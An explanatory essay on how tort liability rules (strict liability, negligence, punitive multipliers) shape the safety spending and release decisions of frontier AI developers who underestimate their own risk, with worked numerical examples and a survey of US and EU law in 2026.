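# Tort liability and AI developers' overconfidence in their own safety

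## How is liability meant to make AI developers careful?

Tort law is the part of private law that determines when someone who has caused harm must compensate the victim. It covers car crashes, polluted wells and faulty drugs, and it applies to new technologies even before any legislature has passed a statute about them. A court that finds for the victim awards compensatory damages, which is money equal to the victim's loss.

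Tort law compensates victims, and it also gives a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes a reason to prevent that harm. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) apply this idea to frontier AI developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, but they argue that the prospect of court judgments and costly settlements can push these companies towards safer practices.

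The pressure from liability, however, depends on the claims a developer expects to face. A developer that sincerely believes its model is safer than it is will expect too few claims, and so will take less care than it would if it knew the true risk.

### Two liability rules, two kinds of decision

Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Lawyers call the level of precaution a court requires "due care". In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of the subject, Shavell (2005) describes negligence as the dominant rule. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

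The risk a firm creates depends on how carefully it acts and on whether and how much it acts. A driver, for example, chooses both a speed and how many miles to drive. For an AI developer, care includes testing a model for dangerous capabilities, guarding it against theft and installing safeguards against misuse. Activity means whether the developer releases the model, and to how many people. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) developed this distinction between care and activity, which matters a good deal for the choice of liability rule.

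Besides liability, firms have a commercial reason to be careful, because customers avoid products that embarrass them. But this pressure can be too weak. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, and finds that the supplier may spend too little on safety because part of the benefit goes to others. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. The case for liability is stronger when the victims never bought anything from the developer, because they can't put pressure on it by taking their business elsewhere.

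### What a well-informed, solvent developer does

Suppose, using figures invented for simplicity, that a developer's model could cause an accident that costs other people $10 billion. The probability of the accident is 1% a year, but a staffed system that monitors for misuse around the clock would reduce it to 0.2%. This precaution costs $60 million a year.

Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. The precaution reduces it from $100 million a year to $20 million. The developer would spend $60 million a year to prevent $80 million of expected harm, so the precaution is worth taking and would leave society $20 million a year better off.

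Shavell's survey gives the general version. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm if the accident happens. The best level of care for society minimizes the total, x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the firm pays x for its precautions and h whenever an accident occurs, so its expected cost is also x + p(x)h, and it minimizes that cost by choosing the same level of care. At that level −p′(x)h = 1, which means that the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar. When precautions are separate yes-or-no choices, the firm takes every one that costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

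Negligence leads to the same level of care by another route. Suppose the court sets due care at the optimal level, x\*. The firm has no reason to spend more, because x\* already frees it from liability. If it spends less, it owes damages when an accident happens, and its expected cost is then at least x\* + p(x\*)h, which is more than x\* alone. So it spends x\*. In the example the two rules compare like this:

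| Developer's expected yearly cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Gain from taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100m | $60m + $20m = $80m | $20m |
| Negligence | $100m | $60m | $40m |

The gain is larger under negligence because the careful firm escapes liability, whereas under strict liability it still pays for the accidents that its precaution fails to prevent. The table slightly overstates the gain under negligence because it assumes that the careless firm pays for every accident, including those that the precaution would not have stopped. If a court makes the victim prove that the missing precaution caused the accident, the careless firm pays less and the gain shrinks towards $20 million.

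American judges have their own version of this calculation, the Hand formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Under the formula, a defendant is negligent if it omitted a precaution for which B < PL. Economists usually read P as the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of an accident. In the example, B is $60 million and PL is 0.8% of $10 billion, or $80 million, so a developer that omits the precaution is negligent.

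Courts rarely do this arithmetic explicitly. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges look to precedent and expert opinion, and treat a breach of a safety statute or of industry standards as strong evidence of negligence.

Courts also need more information to apply negligence than strict liability. According to Shavell's survey, a court needs to observe only the harm under strict liability, while under negligence it must also determine the right level of care and how much care the firm took. If a court cannot observe some part of a firm's care, it cannot include that part in the standard, and negligence gives the firm no reason to get it right. For an AI developer, that part might be how hard its own testers tried to make the model misbehave.

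### The decision to release

Strict liability and negligence give a careful developer different incentives to release a model. Under strict liability, the developer pays $60 million for the precaution and expects to pay $20 million in damages, so it will release the model only if the model is worth more than $80 million a year to it. That is also the full cost to society. Under negligence, the developer pays only the $60 million. If the model is worth $70 million a year, the developer releases it and society loses $10 million a year. Shavell showed more generally that negligence leads to too much of a risky activity, and that the excess matters more when more expected harm remains after due care.

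That result assumes that a model is worth as much to its developer as it is to society. Ramakrishnan rejects this assumption in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. He argues that AI models bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer, so strict liability could keep useful models or capabilities off the market.

Shavell (2018) had already answered the general form of this objection in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, proposing to keep strict liability and subsidise the activity for its benefits to others. Ramakrishnan replies that even a heavily subsidised developer would have a strong reason to block any particular function that could lead to a claim, such as writing code that one user in thousands might misuse. Only a very finely targeted subsidy would help, and he doubts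 anyone could run one.

Ramakrishnan's reply is persuasive for capabilities with both good and bad uses. It is much weaker when a model plainly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a psychotic user's delusions, and he accepts that a carefully drawn strict liability rule for such cases would largely avoid his objection.

### Whose probability?

So far, each probability has stood for both how often accidents happen and how often the developer expects them when it decides what to spend on precautions. Shavell's basic model uses p(x) for both. A real developer has only its own risk estimate, meaning its judgement of how likely its model is to cause harm, and how much. It acts on that estimate now, but the true probability determines how often it pays damages later.

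The belief factor, t, is the developer's estimated probability of harm divided by the true probability. A developer with t = 1 is calibrated, meaning its estimates match how often harm occurs. A developer is overconfident if it sincerely holds an estimate with t below 1 when the evidence warrants a higher estimate. The simplest version assumes that t is the same with and without the precaution and that the developer is right about the size of the harm. Under strict liability, the developer then perceives its cost as x + t·p(x)·h and believes the precaution prevents t × $80 million of harm.

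Suppose t = 0.5. The developer believes that the yearly risk is 0.5% and that the precaution would cut it to 0.1%. It rejects the precaution because it expects $40 million of benefit at a cost of $60 million. Its arithmetic is correct, but it started from a risk estimate that was too low. How much of the incentive to take care remains depends partly on the liability rule, because under negligence the developer also has to consider what a court would count as due care.

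Using a single t is a simplification, because a developer may misjudge some risks more than others. It might be right that the risk would be 0.2% with the new precaution, but wrongly think that its existing safeguards have already brought the risk down to 0.3%. It would then see only $10 million of benefit in the precaution. A single t can therefore understate how much a particular misjudgement distorts a decision.

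Experience is unlikely to correct a developer that underestimates the risk of a rare harm. If the true risk of an accident is 1% a year, the developer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. If the risk were 0.5%, as the developer estimates, that chance would be about 95%. Ten years without an accident is therefore almost no evidence of which figure is right.

### Three reasons for too little care

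A developer might leave out a worthwhile precaution because it sincerely believes the risk is low. There are two other possible reasons, and people often confuse them.

Liability deters a firm less when the firm is "judgment-proof", meaning that it cannot pay the full damages it may owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows why this happens even when the firm knows the risk exactly. An injurer with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because it can lose no more than it has.

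In the running example, a calibrated developer with $5 billion in assets treats the $10 billion accident as a $5 billion one. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts its expected payments from $50 million to $10 million, so the developer declines to spend $60 million to save $40 million. The solvent developer with t = 0.5 made the same calculation and reached the same result. The calibrated developer would need $7.5 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself under strict liability. Under negligence it would need only $6 billion, because taking due care eliminates its entire expected payment, which is 1% of its assets. Shavell proves that, in general, the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence but does not go away.

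A judgment-proof firm may also take on activities that it should avoid. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Such a firm also won't be eager to insure. If the injurer with $30,000 bought full cover for the $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would go towards losses that it would never have to pay if uninsured.

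The largest AI developers could probably pay a $10 billion judgment, but smaller ones could not. Van der Merwe and colleagues see a firm limit on what tort law can do about a catastrophe that kills thousands of people, because a company cannot pay more than it has. They add that judges sometimes restrict liability for enormous harms even when the defendant could pay more.

**Indifference or deliberate understatement.** A developer may know the risk, have the money to pay for the harm, and still skip the precaution. Its managers may care more about launching before a rival than about a court judgment that comes after they have left. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that a final judgment can come years or even decades after a claim is filed. Managers may also know the true risk but give the public or regulators a lower figure, hoping to avoid blame. A developer that correctly believes the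 risk is 1% but publishes 0.5% still has t = 1, because t measures what the developer believes.

These developers look alike from outside because each has failed to buy the same $60 million precaution, but they call for different remedies. Requiring developers to hold enough capital to pay for the harm they might cause would expose the judgment-proof firm to the full $10 billion, but it would not change the beliefs of a solvent firm with t = 0.5. Punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss and are meant to punish or deter, are mainly useful against indifferent or dishonest developers.

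Honest error and indifference can overlap, and liability itself may be part of the reason. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. If a developer skips a test because a jury might see the results, it may sincerely believe its low estimate of the risk, but that belief results from its choice not to look. He considers this effect serious enough to make liability on its own "in certain respects perverse", and he calls for regulation that applies before harm occurs.

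### The law at the end of 2026

In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, made by judges. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Stricter rules might apply to them in two ways, both uncertain.

One relevant body of law is products liability, which covers defective products and mixes strict and fault-based standards. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss a suit over harm to a teenager from a chatbot, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Similar suits against OpenAI followed.

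The other route is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally refused to apply this rule to sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to their users, and that the rule fits less well as an activity becomes more common.

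Negligence law also leaves some losses uncovered. It protects people against physical injury and property damage, but imposes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, who has no negligence claim against anyone under existing doctrine. If most of the $10 billion in the running example were lost income that didn't result from injury or property damage, the developer might owe only a fraction of it and would have correspondingly less incentive to be careful, even at t = 1.

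State legislatures have made some limited changes to liability law. One California statute stops defendants from arguing, as a defence to civil liability, that an AI system acted autonomously. Another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

Members of Congress have made many proposals on AI liability. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue AI developers on products-liability principles. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn that would expose developers to negligence, strict liability and warranty claims. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on another Senate draft, which includes a duty of care for AI firms and a clause overriding state AI laws. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft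 that would make it easier to sue developers, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026). A business leaders' group was still calling for AI liability rules after the midterm elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The **European Union** has moved towards strict liability. A new Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) sets out the main changes. Software counts as a product however it is delivered, including as a cloud service, and the provider of an AI system has the same liability as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially. Courts can order defendants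 to disclose evidence and may presume that the product was defective if they fail to do so.

Liability under the Directive is somewhat narrower than the strict liability of the economic model. Claimants need not show that anyone was careless, but Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A developer pays nothing under the Directive if its model causes harm without being defective. Only natural persons can claim, so if the $10 billion accident were a cyberattack that shut down thousands of companies, those companies could not recover their losses under the Directive.

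The Directive takes effect through national statutes, which countries are adopting at different speeds. Germany published its new Product Liability Act on 27 October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Spain was still at an early stage in late October, according to The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The old and new regimes will probably run side by side for about ten years, according to the same article.

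Claims outside the Directive depend largely on each country's own law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Italy has filled some of them with a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by AI systems a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer (Mondaq, *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*). The Parliament's centrist parties disagreed openly in October over whether the Union as a whole should try again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

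## Does liability still work on a developer that underestimates its own risk?

Liability still makes a mildly overconfident developer careful, but its effect weakens as the developer's overconfidence grows. How overconfident a developer can be before liability no longer makes it careful depends on the liability rule and on how reliably courts apply it.

In the running example, the expected harm from a $10 billion accident is $100 million a year, and a monitoring system that costs $60 million a year cuts it to $20 million. We assume for now that the developer can pay any judgment in full, and that its belief factor, t, is the same with and without monitoring.

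### How much error each rule can absorb

Under strict liability, the developer expects monitoring to save it t × $80 million a year, so it buys the system only if t is at least 0.75.

Now suppose the rule is negligence and due care clearly includes monitoring. A developer that monitors owes nothing, so monitoring appears to save it the t × $100 million a year it would otherwise expect to pay. The developer buys monitoring if t is at least 0.6.

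| Belief factor (t) | Perceived saving, strict liability | Buys monitoring? | Perceived saving, negligence | Buys monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $80m | Yes | $100m | Yes |
| 0.8 | $64m | Yes | $80m | Yes |
| 0.7 | $56m | No | $70m | Yes |
| 0.5 | $40m | No | $50m | No |

Under negligence, a developer that monitors also avoids liability for the accidents that happen despite monitoring. This extra saving partly makes up for the developer's underestimate of its own risk.

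The t in these thresholds can also include a mistake about the size of the harm. If a developer estimates the probability of an accident at 80% of its true value and expects $7 billion in harm when the true figure is $10 billion, its combined factor is 0.56, which is too low under either rule.

Negligence loses its advantage if investigators can tell which accidents monitoring would have stopped, because the careless developer then pays only for those. Its perceived saving falls to t × $80 million, and the threshold rises to 0.75, the same as under strict liability. If they can't tell, a court may reason that monitoring would have stopped four accidents in five, which meets the civil test of "more likely than not". The developer would then pay for every accident. However, judges are often wary of purely statistical proof.

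Negligence can have a larger advantage when care comes in degrees, as most care does. Under strict liability, an overconfident developer chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize x + t·p(x)·h, so it stops where −p′(x)h = 1/t. At t = 0.5, it stops when one more dollar would still prevent two dollars of expected harm. Every reduction in t reduces care. Under negligence, the developer spends the required amount, x\*, as long as x\* is no more than the lowest total cost it would expect if it ignored the standard. A calibrated developer gains a good deal by complying, so a developer that underestimates its risk only slightly still complies.

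In another invented case, expected yearly harm halves whenever spending on care doubles. The best level of spending is $60 million, which leaves $60 million of expected yearly harm.

| Belief factor (t) | Care under strict liability | Expected harm | Care under negligence | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $60m | $60m | $60m | $60m |
| 0.5 | $42m | $85m | $60m | $60m |
| 0.3 | $33m | $110m | $60m | $60m |
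| 0.2 | $27m | $134m | $27m | $134m |

Here the developer meets the negligence standard until t falls below 0.25. Below that, it no longer meets the standard and takes the same care it would under strict liability. The cutoff is lower than in the monitoring example because more harm remains after due care, so compliance frees the developer from a larger liability.

*Optimism and auditor liability* (Bigus, 2016) finds the same pattern in a model of auditors who overestimate their chances of finding material mistakes. Negligence distorts their incentives less than strict liability if the required care is close to the efficient level. If the required care is too high, they ignore the standard and take the same inadequate care as they would under strict liability.

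A court can't safely offset overconfidence by demanding extra care. Suppose it required a second safeguard that costs $30 million a year and prevents almost no harm, raising the cost of compliance from $60 million to $90 million. A developer with t = 0.7 expects to save only $70 million by complying. It would have installed monitoring under the original standard, but now it would rather risk paying damages and installs neither safeguard.

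### When the standard is vague or the court is wrong

Negligence law rarely specifies in advance which safeguards a developer must use. A jury decides after an accident whether the developer was careful enough, and it may require too much care or too little.

Suppose courts err in 10% of cases, excusing one careless developer in ten and making one careful developer in ten pay. Monitoring then reduces expected payments from t × $90 million to t × $2 million, so the developer buys it if t is at least about 0.68. The threshold rises to 0.75 if the error rate is one in six, where negligence loses its advantage over strict liability, and to 0.79 if it is one in five. If courts err in one case in three, even a calibrated developer is indifferent between buying monitoring and going without.

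The developer's decision depends on the error rate it expects from courts, so overconfidence about a lawsuit compounds overconfidence about the model. A company that is proud of its safety work may think it could persuade a jury that monitoring was unnecessary. If it expects to win three in ten of the cases it should lose, and its compliant rivals never lose a case, it buys monitoring only if t is at least 0.86.

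A vague negligence standard can also encourage care. If each additional safeguard makes a finding of negligence less likely, a developer has an extra reason to add safeguards, because avoiding that finding saves it the whole award. This may help explain why Bigus finds that growing optimism can still favour a negligence rule under a vague standard, provided the standard is strict enough or the auditor optimistic enough. The simple error rates above leave out this effect because monitoring there is a yes-or-no choice.

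A more serious problem arises if the court underestimates the risk too. Under the Hand formula, a court that believes the accident is half as likely as it really is will compare a $60 million burden with $40 million of prevented harm, and conclude that a reasonable developer could do without monitoring. Negligence then gives even a calibrated developer no reason to buy the monitoring system, whereas strict liability still gives a reason to any developer with t of at least 0.75.

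If most of the experts who advise the courts have worked for AI developers and share their outlook, the court may underestimate the risk just as the defendant did. Negligence therefore protects poorly against optimism shared by the whole field, though it works well when one developer is unusually optimistic. Hindsight has the opposite effect, since people tend to overestimate how predictable an accident was once it has happened.

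### The decision to release

Overconfidence affects whether a developer releases a model, as well as how much care it takes. Strict liability normally has the advantage in controlling release decisions, but an overconfident developer counts only the fraction t of its expected damages as a cost of release.

At t = 0.8 the developer buys monitoring under both rules. Under strict liability it perceives a yearly cost of $76 million, close to the true $80 million, and releases the model only if the model is worth more than $76 million. Under negligence it considers only the $60 million it spends on monitoring, so strict liability leads to the better decision about release.

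At t = 0.7, which rule is better depends on how much the model is worth. Under strict liability, the developer skips monitoring and expects to pay $70 million, although the true cost to society is $100 million. Under negligence, it installs monitoring and releases any model worth more than $60 million, at a true cost of $80 million. If the model is worth $65 million, strict liability is better because it keeps the model off the market. If the model is worth $90 million, the developer releases it under both rules, and society is $20 million better off under negligence.

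It also matters what the developer is overconfident about. A developer that overestimates a safeguard may buy it and still release too much. Suppose it correctly puts the risk without monitoring at 1% but thinks monitoring would eliminate that risk. It will value the monitoring system at $100 million and buy it under either rule. But it will then expect no accidents, so even under strict liability it will release any model worth more than $60 million.

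### Raising damages to offset the error

If a developer sees only half of its expected liability, a court could in principle double the damages. Suppose the developer has to pay m times the victim's loss. Under strict liability, it then believes that monitoring saves m × t × $80 million, so it buys the system if m is at least 0.75/t.

To induce the developer to take this precaution, damages must be at least 1.5 times the loss at t = 0.5 and 7.5 times the loss at t = 0.1. Restoring the right incentive for every precaution requires m = 1/t, which means doubling damages at t = 0.5 and multiplying them by ten at t = 0.1.

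Economists have long used similar arithmetic to justify punitive damages. If injurers escape liability half the time, doubling the damages restores their expected payment. But a court may be able to estimate from past claims how often injurers escape, whereas t depends on what one company privately believes. Courts also award punitive damages only under certain legal conditions, which a sincere mistake may not meet.

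No multiplier works when a developer believes its risk is zero (t = 0), because any multiple of zero is still zero. Parisi and Luppi, citing Eric Posner's *Probability Errors* (2003), describe two ways people arrive at this belief in *Más allá de la Responsabilidad*. A person may think that the accident will not happen at all, or that a little precaution reduces its probability to zero.

The second belief is perhaps more plausible for an AI developer. A developer that wrongly believes its $5 million filter has eliminated the risk will see no benefit in monitoring, however high the damages. A negligence rule won't change its decision either, since it expects no accident and therefore no lawsuit. Only a penalty that doesn't depend on harm could give this developer a reason to buy the monitoring system.

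A damages multiplier set for a very overconfident developer would be too high for a calibrated one. Suppose every developer faces strict liability at 7.5 times the loss. The calibrated developer spends $60 million a year on monitoring, which leaves $20 million in expected harm, so it expects to pay $150 million in damages. Its total yearly cost is $210 million, while the true social cost is $80 million. If its model is worth $200 million a year, the developer keeps it off the market, and society loses a net benefit of $120 million. If it releases the model, it will pay up to $7.50 for any further precaution that prevents $1 of harm.

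A multiplier of 1.5 distorts much less. The calibrated developer expects to pay $30 million in damages after installing monitoring, so its total cost is $90 million, only $10 million too high. A modest increase in damages can therefore correct moderate overconfidence while overcharging calibrated developers fairly little. It works poorly when developers' errors are very large or vary so much that no single multiplier suits most developers.

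Higher damages do less harm under a clear negligence standard, because a developer that takes due care owes nothing however high the multiplier is. The multiplier needed to induce monitoring is 0.6/t, or 6 at t = 0.1. Court errors weaken the protection for careful developers. If courts wrongly hold one careful developer in ten liable and award 7.5 times the loss, a calibrated developer with monitoring expects to pay $15 million a year.

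Bigus finds that punitive damages counteract auditors' optimism especially well under strict liability. This makes sense because any optimism reduces care under strict liability, so the damages have more to correct. Under a precise negligence rule, higher damages change the behaviour only of people who would otherwise ignore the standard.

The developer also has to be able to pay the multiplied damages. A multiplier of 7.5 turns the $10 billion accident into a $75 billion judgment. A developer with $20 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its effective multiplier for this accident is 2. At t = 0.1, it would expect monitoring to save it only $16 million, which is less than the $60 million cost.

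### Should the law forgive optimism?

Luppi and Parisi (2016) conclude in *Optimal liability for optimistic tortfeasors* that shielding optimistic tortfeasors (people who commit torts) from liability "may often" be the most effective way to correct their optimism. They call this a "surprising conclusion". Their 2013 working paper of the same title made the weaker claim that this is true "in some circumstances". Raising damages, by contrast, assumes that an optimistic person needs a stronger threat.

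The working paper combines two biases. People tend to think they are better than average, and a "blind spot bias" keeps them from fully correcting for this. Because of the second bias, information doesn't reliably correct the first. Parisi and Luppi point out that people may underestimate their own risk even when they have accurate figures for the average risk. A driver can accept the national accident statistics and still believe they apply to other drivers.

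Parisi and Luppi's model includes victims as well as injurers. In their example, a driver thinks he can safely speed through a crossing, and a pedestrian thinks she can get across before the car arrives. Each could prevent the accident, but both underestimate the danger. The legal question is whether to hold an optimistic person liable for the resulting harm or excuse them because their only failing was a biased perception of the risk.

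Excusing the driver from liability could help in such a case. The pedestrian could no longer expect compensation for her injuries, so she might take more care, for example by waiting at the kerb. If the driver was hardly responding to the threat of liability anyway, her extra care may outweigh the care he stops taking. But this depends on how strongly each of them responds, and the pedestrian also underestimates her own risk.

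The argument does not apply to victims who cannot protect themselves. A person who catches a disease engineered with the help of an AI model could have done nothing to avoid it. Excusing the developer would remove its incentive to take care without giving anyone else a useful one. In the running example, a developer with t = 0.8 buys monitoring under either rule. If it knew a court would excuse its sincere optimism, it would skip the monitoring and save the $60 million. It would also have even less reason to investigate its own risks. Ramakrishnan sees a danger that liability discourages such investigation even without the excuse.

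Some victims of AI accidents can take precautions. For example, a business that uses an AI agent to write software can limit the agent's access to its customer database. For accidents of this kind, Luppi and Parisi make a less radical proposal, which is to use comparative negligence instead of contributory negligence. Under contributory negligence, a victim whose carelessness helped cause the accident recovers nothing, while under comparative negligence the court reduces the damages according to the victim's share of the fault. Economists traditionally thought the two rules had the same effect on care, but Luppi and Parisi find that comparative negligence is better when people are optimistic.

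Even when victims can take care, it is not always sensible to rely on them to do so. Parisi and Luppi discuss *Skyhook Corp. v. Jasper*, a 1977 case about a crane that touched a high-voltage line. The manufacturer could have insulated the crane cheaply, but it only warned operators to stay ten feet away from power lines. The operator did not follow the warning, and the court refused to treat the crane as unreasonably dangerous. A later court overruled the decision. Parisi and Luppi argue that manufacturers usually know their products better than users do, and can more easily design a safer product than make every user understand the danger. An AI developer that relies on a warning in its terms of service is in much the same position as the crane manufacturer.

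### Is the developer wrong, or does it merely disagree?

The thresholds above assume that harm has a true probability, which the developer underestimates. Economists who study liability under uncertainty disagree about which rule is better, partly because they don't all make this assumption.

Joshua Teitelbaum's *A Unilateral Accident Model under Ambiguity* (2007) examines accidents that only the injurer can prevent, when the injurer lacks full confidence in its own estimate of the odds ("ambiguity"). An optimistic injurer gives extra weight to the best outcome, and a pessimistic one to the worst. Teitelbaum finds that greater optimism reduces care. He also finds that neither strict liability nor negligence is generally efficient under ambiguity, but that negligence is more robust to it. This agrees with the arithmetic for a single overconfident developer.

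The result depends on how the model represents uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Beliefs on Damages and Civil Liability Theories*, Mondello considers injurers who are uncertain about the cost of a major accident. If the court and the regulator agree, injurers take the same level of care under both rules, and that level is below the ideal. If the court and the regulator disagree, which rule is better depends on how optimistic the injurer is.

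In *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, Franzoni (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Teitelbaum. He finds that strict liability with damages above the victim's loss is the best rule when injurers are more optimistic than victims, and he recommends negligence when injurers are more pessimistic.

Franzoni treats both sides' beliefs as reasonable. He has in mind new technologies, and rare accidents, for which the available evidence is compatible with more than one probability. The injurer and the victim have different estimates, p_I(x) and p_V(x), of the probability of harm at a given level of care. They agree about the size of the harm, h, and neither is mistaken in a way that the lawmaker could correct. Franzoni therefore adds up the costs as each side sees them. If the injurer pays damages d under strict liability, the total is

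c(x) + p_V(x)h + [p_I(x) − p_V(x)]d,

where c(x) is the cost of care. The last term comes from the disagreement. If the injurer thinks harm less likely than the victim does, that term is negative, and a dollar of promised damages costs the injurer less, by its own estimate, than it is worth to the victim by hers.

In the running example, suppose potential victims put the risk at 1% without monitoring and 0.2% with it, while the developer puts it at 0.7% and 0.14%. Under negligence, if the standard of care is based on the victims' estimates, the developer installs monitoring and the victims bear the remaining risk. Under strict liability with damages equal to the loss, the developer skips monitoring and the victims expect full compensation.

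| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's cost, by its own estimate | $70m | $60m |
| Victims' cost, by their own estimate | $0 | $20m |
| **Total by Franzoni's method** | **$70m** | **$80m** |
| Total if the victims' estimate is true | $100m | $80m |
| Total if the developer's estimate is true | $70m | $74m |

By Franzoni's method strict liability is better, even though the developer leaves out the precaution. The same is true if the developer happens to be right, because monitoring then prevents only $56 million of harm at a cost of $60 million. If the victims are right, strict liability costs society an extra $20 million a year. Teitelbaum's approach judges the outcome by the correct probability, and an injurer's excessive optimism has no claim to influence the result. (Franzoni's own summary of Teitelbaum describes the victims as the ones facing ambiguity, but in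 Teitelbaum's article it is the injurer.)

The same disagreement about risk is the reason for setting damages above the loss. Without monitoring, another $1 billion of damages costs the developer $7 million a year by its own estimate and is worth $10 million a year to the victims by theirs. Franzoni compares the extra compensation to a lottery ticket that the victim values at more than it costs the injurer. Damages still need a limit, because higher damages also push the injurer to spend more on care, eventually far more than the value of the harm prevented.

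One objection is that this gain is like the gain from a bet. Two people who disagree about a horse race can both be happy to bet on it, but the bet doesn't increase their combined wealth. Franzoni therefore applies a stricter test, under which a change must also benefit both sides under at least one belief that they could share. Moving from negligence to ordinary strict liability passes, because both sides can agree that the injurer's estimate should guide precautions if it is correct. Going further, to damages above the loss, passes only if it doesn't increase spending on precautions too much.

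A change passes the test if some shared belief would justify it, even if that belief is false. When a developer is overconfident, meaning its risk estimate is lower than the evidence warrants, the apparent gain from trading on the disagreement is no reason to prefer strict liability. Franzoni's argument is stronger where the evidence is consistent with both estimates. This may be common with rare AI accidents, because years without one provide little evidence about the true risk.

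Franzoni mentions AI as a field in which consumers might reasonably be sceptical of new products, and he suggests that strict liability with damages that exceed the loss would then benefit both consumers and industry. He argues that firms in a competitive market would choose such a rule themselves, because generous compensation would attract wary customers. That argument does not extend to people who never bought the product and have no contract with the developer. His main model does cover them, but it assumes that lawmakers can find out what both sides believe and that neither side can manipulate its belief. If higher damages depended on a developer being more optimistic than the public, the developer could try to avoid them by claiming to be more worried than it was.

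## Do liability rules favour the developers who overrate their own safety?

Strict liability stops most developers from releasing a model that does more harm than it is worth, but those it fails to stop are mainly the ones that underestimate the harm. This is a selection effect, meaning it changes which firms are active in the market rather than how each firm behaves. It can arise even if developers' risk estimates are right on average.

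### How selection works

Developers of similar models reach different risk estimates because they run different tests and read ambiguous results differently. Under strict liability, each developer releases its model if it expects to earn more from the release than it would pay in damages. So if they would all earn about the same, the developers that release must have lower risk estimates than those that hold back.

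Suppose releasing a new kind of model would cause $100 million of expected harm and earn its developer $70 million, which is also the model's value to society. Five developers, each able to pay any damages in full, are considering a release. Their estimates of the harm are independent and correct on average, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $30 million, so about two in three fall between $70 million and $130 million.

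Each developer has a 16% chance of estimating the harm at below $70 million and therefore releasing. There is a 58% chance that at least one of the five releases. Developers that release estimate the harm at about $54 million on average, so their average belief factor is 0.54. Those that hold back estimate it at about $109 million on average.

The chance of a release rises quickly with the number of developers:

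| Number of developers | Chance that at least one releases |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Strict liability still prevents most of the expected harm here. Without liability, all five developers would release and the expected harm would be $500 million. Under strict liability, an average of 0.8 developers release and the expected harm is $79 million. However, the developers who still release are much more optimistic about their own safety than the industry as a whole, and they may earn more than they would without liability because their more cautious rivals stay out of the market.

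Selection matters much less when the model is worth releasing. If it earned $130 million, 84% of developers would release it, and those developers would estimate the harm at $91 million on average, close to the truth. Better evidence also reduces the chance of a harmful release. If the standard deviation of developers' estimates were $10 million instead of $30 million, the chance that any of the five would release the harmful model would fall below 1%.

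Suppose developers also differ in how much they stand to earn, as they do in practice, and that their earnings vary independently of their estimates, with an average of $70 million and a standard deviation of $40 million. Developers that release then put the harm at $78 million on average, which is still too low, but they earn $109 million on average, so their releases are worth slightly more than they cost. A developer that releases when others hold back may therefore have an unusually low risk estimate or more to gain.

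### The winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse

Auction theorists call this problem the winner's curse. When several bidders estimate the value of the same object, the one with the highest estimate usually wins. If the estimates are right on average, the winner has probably paid too much.

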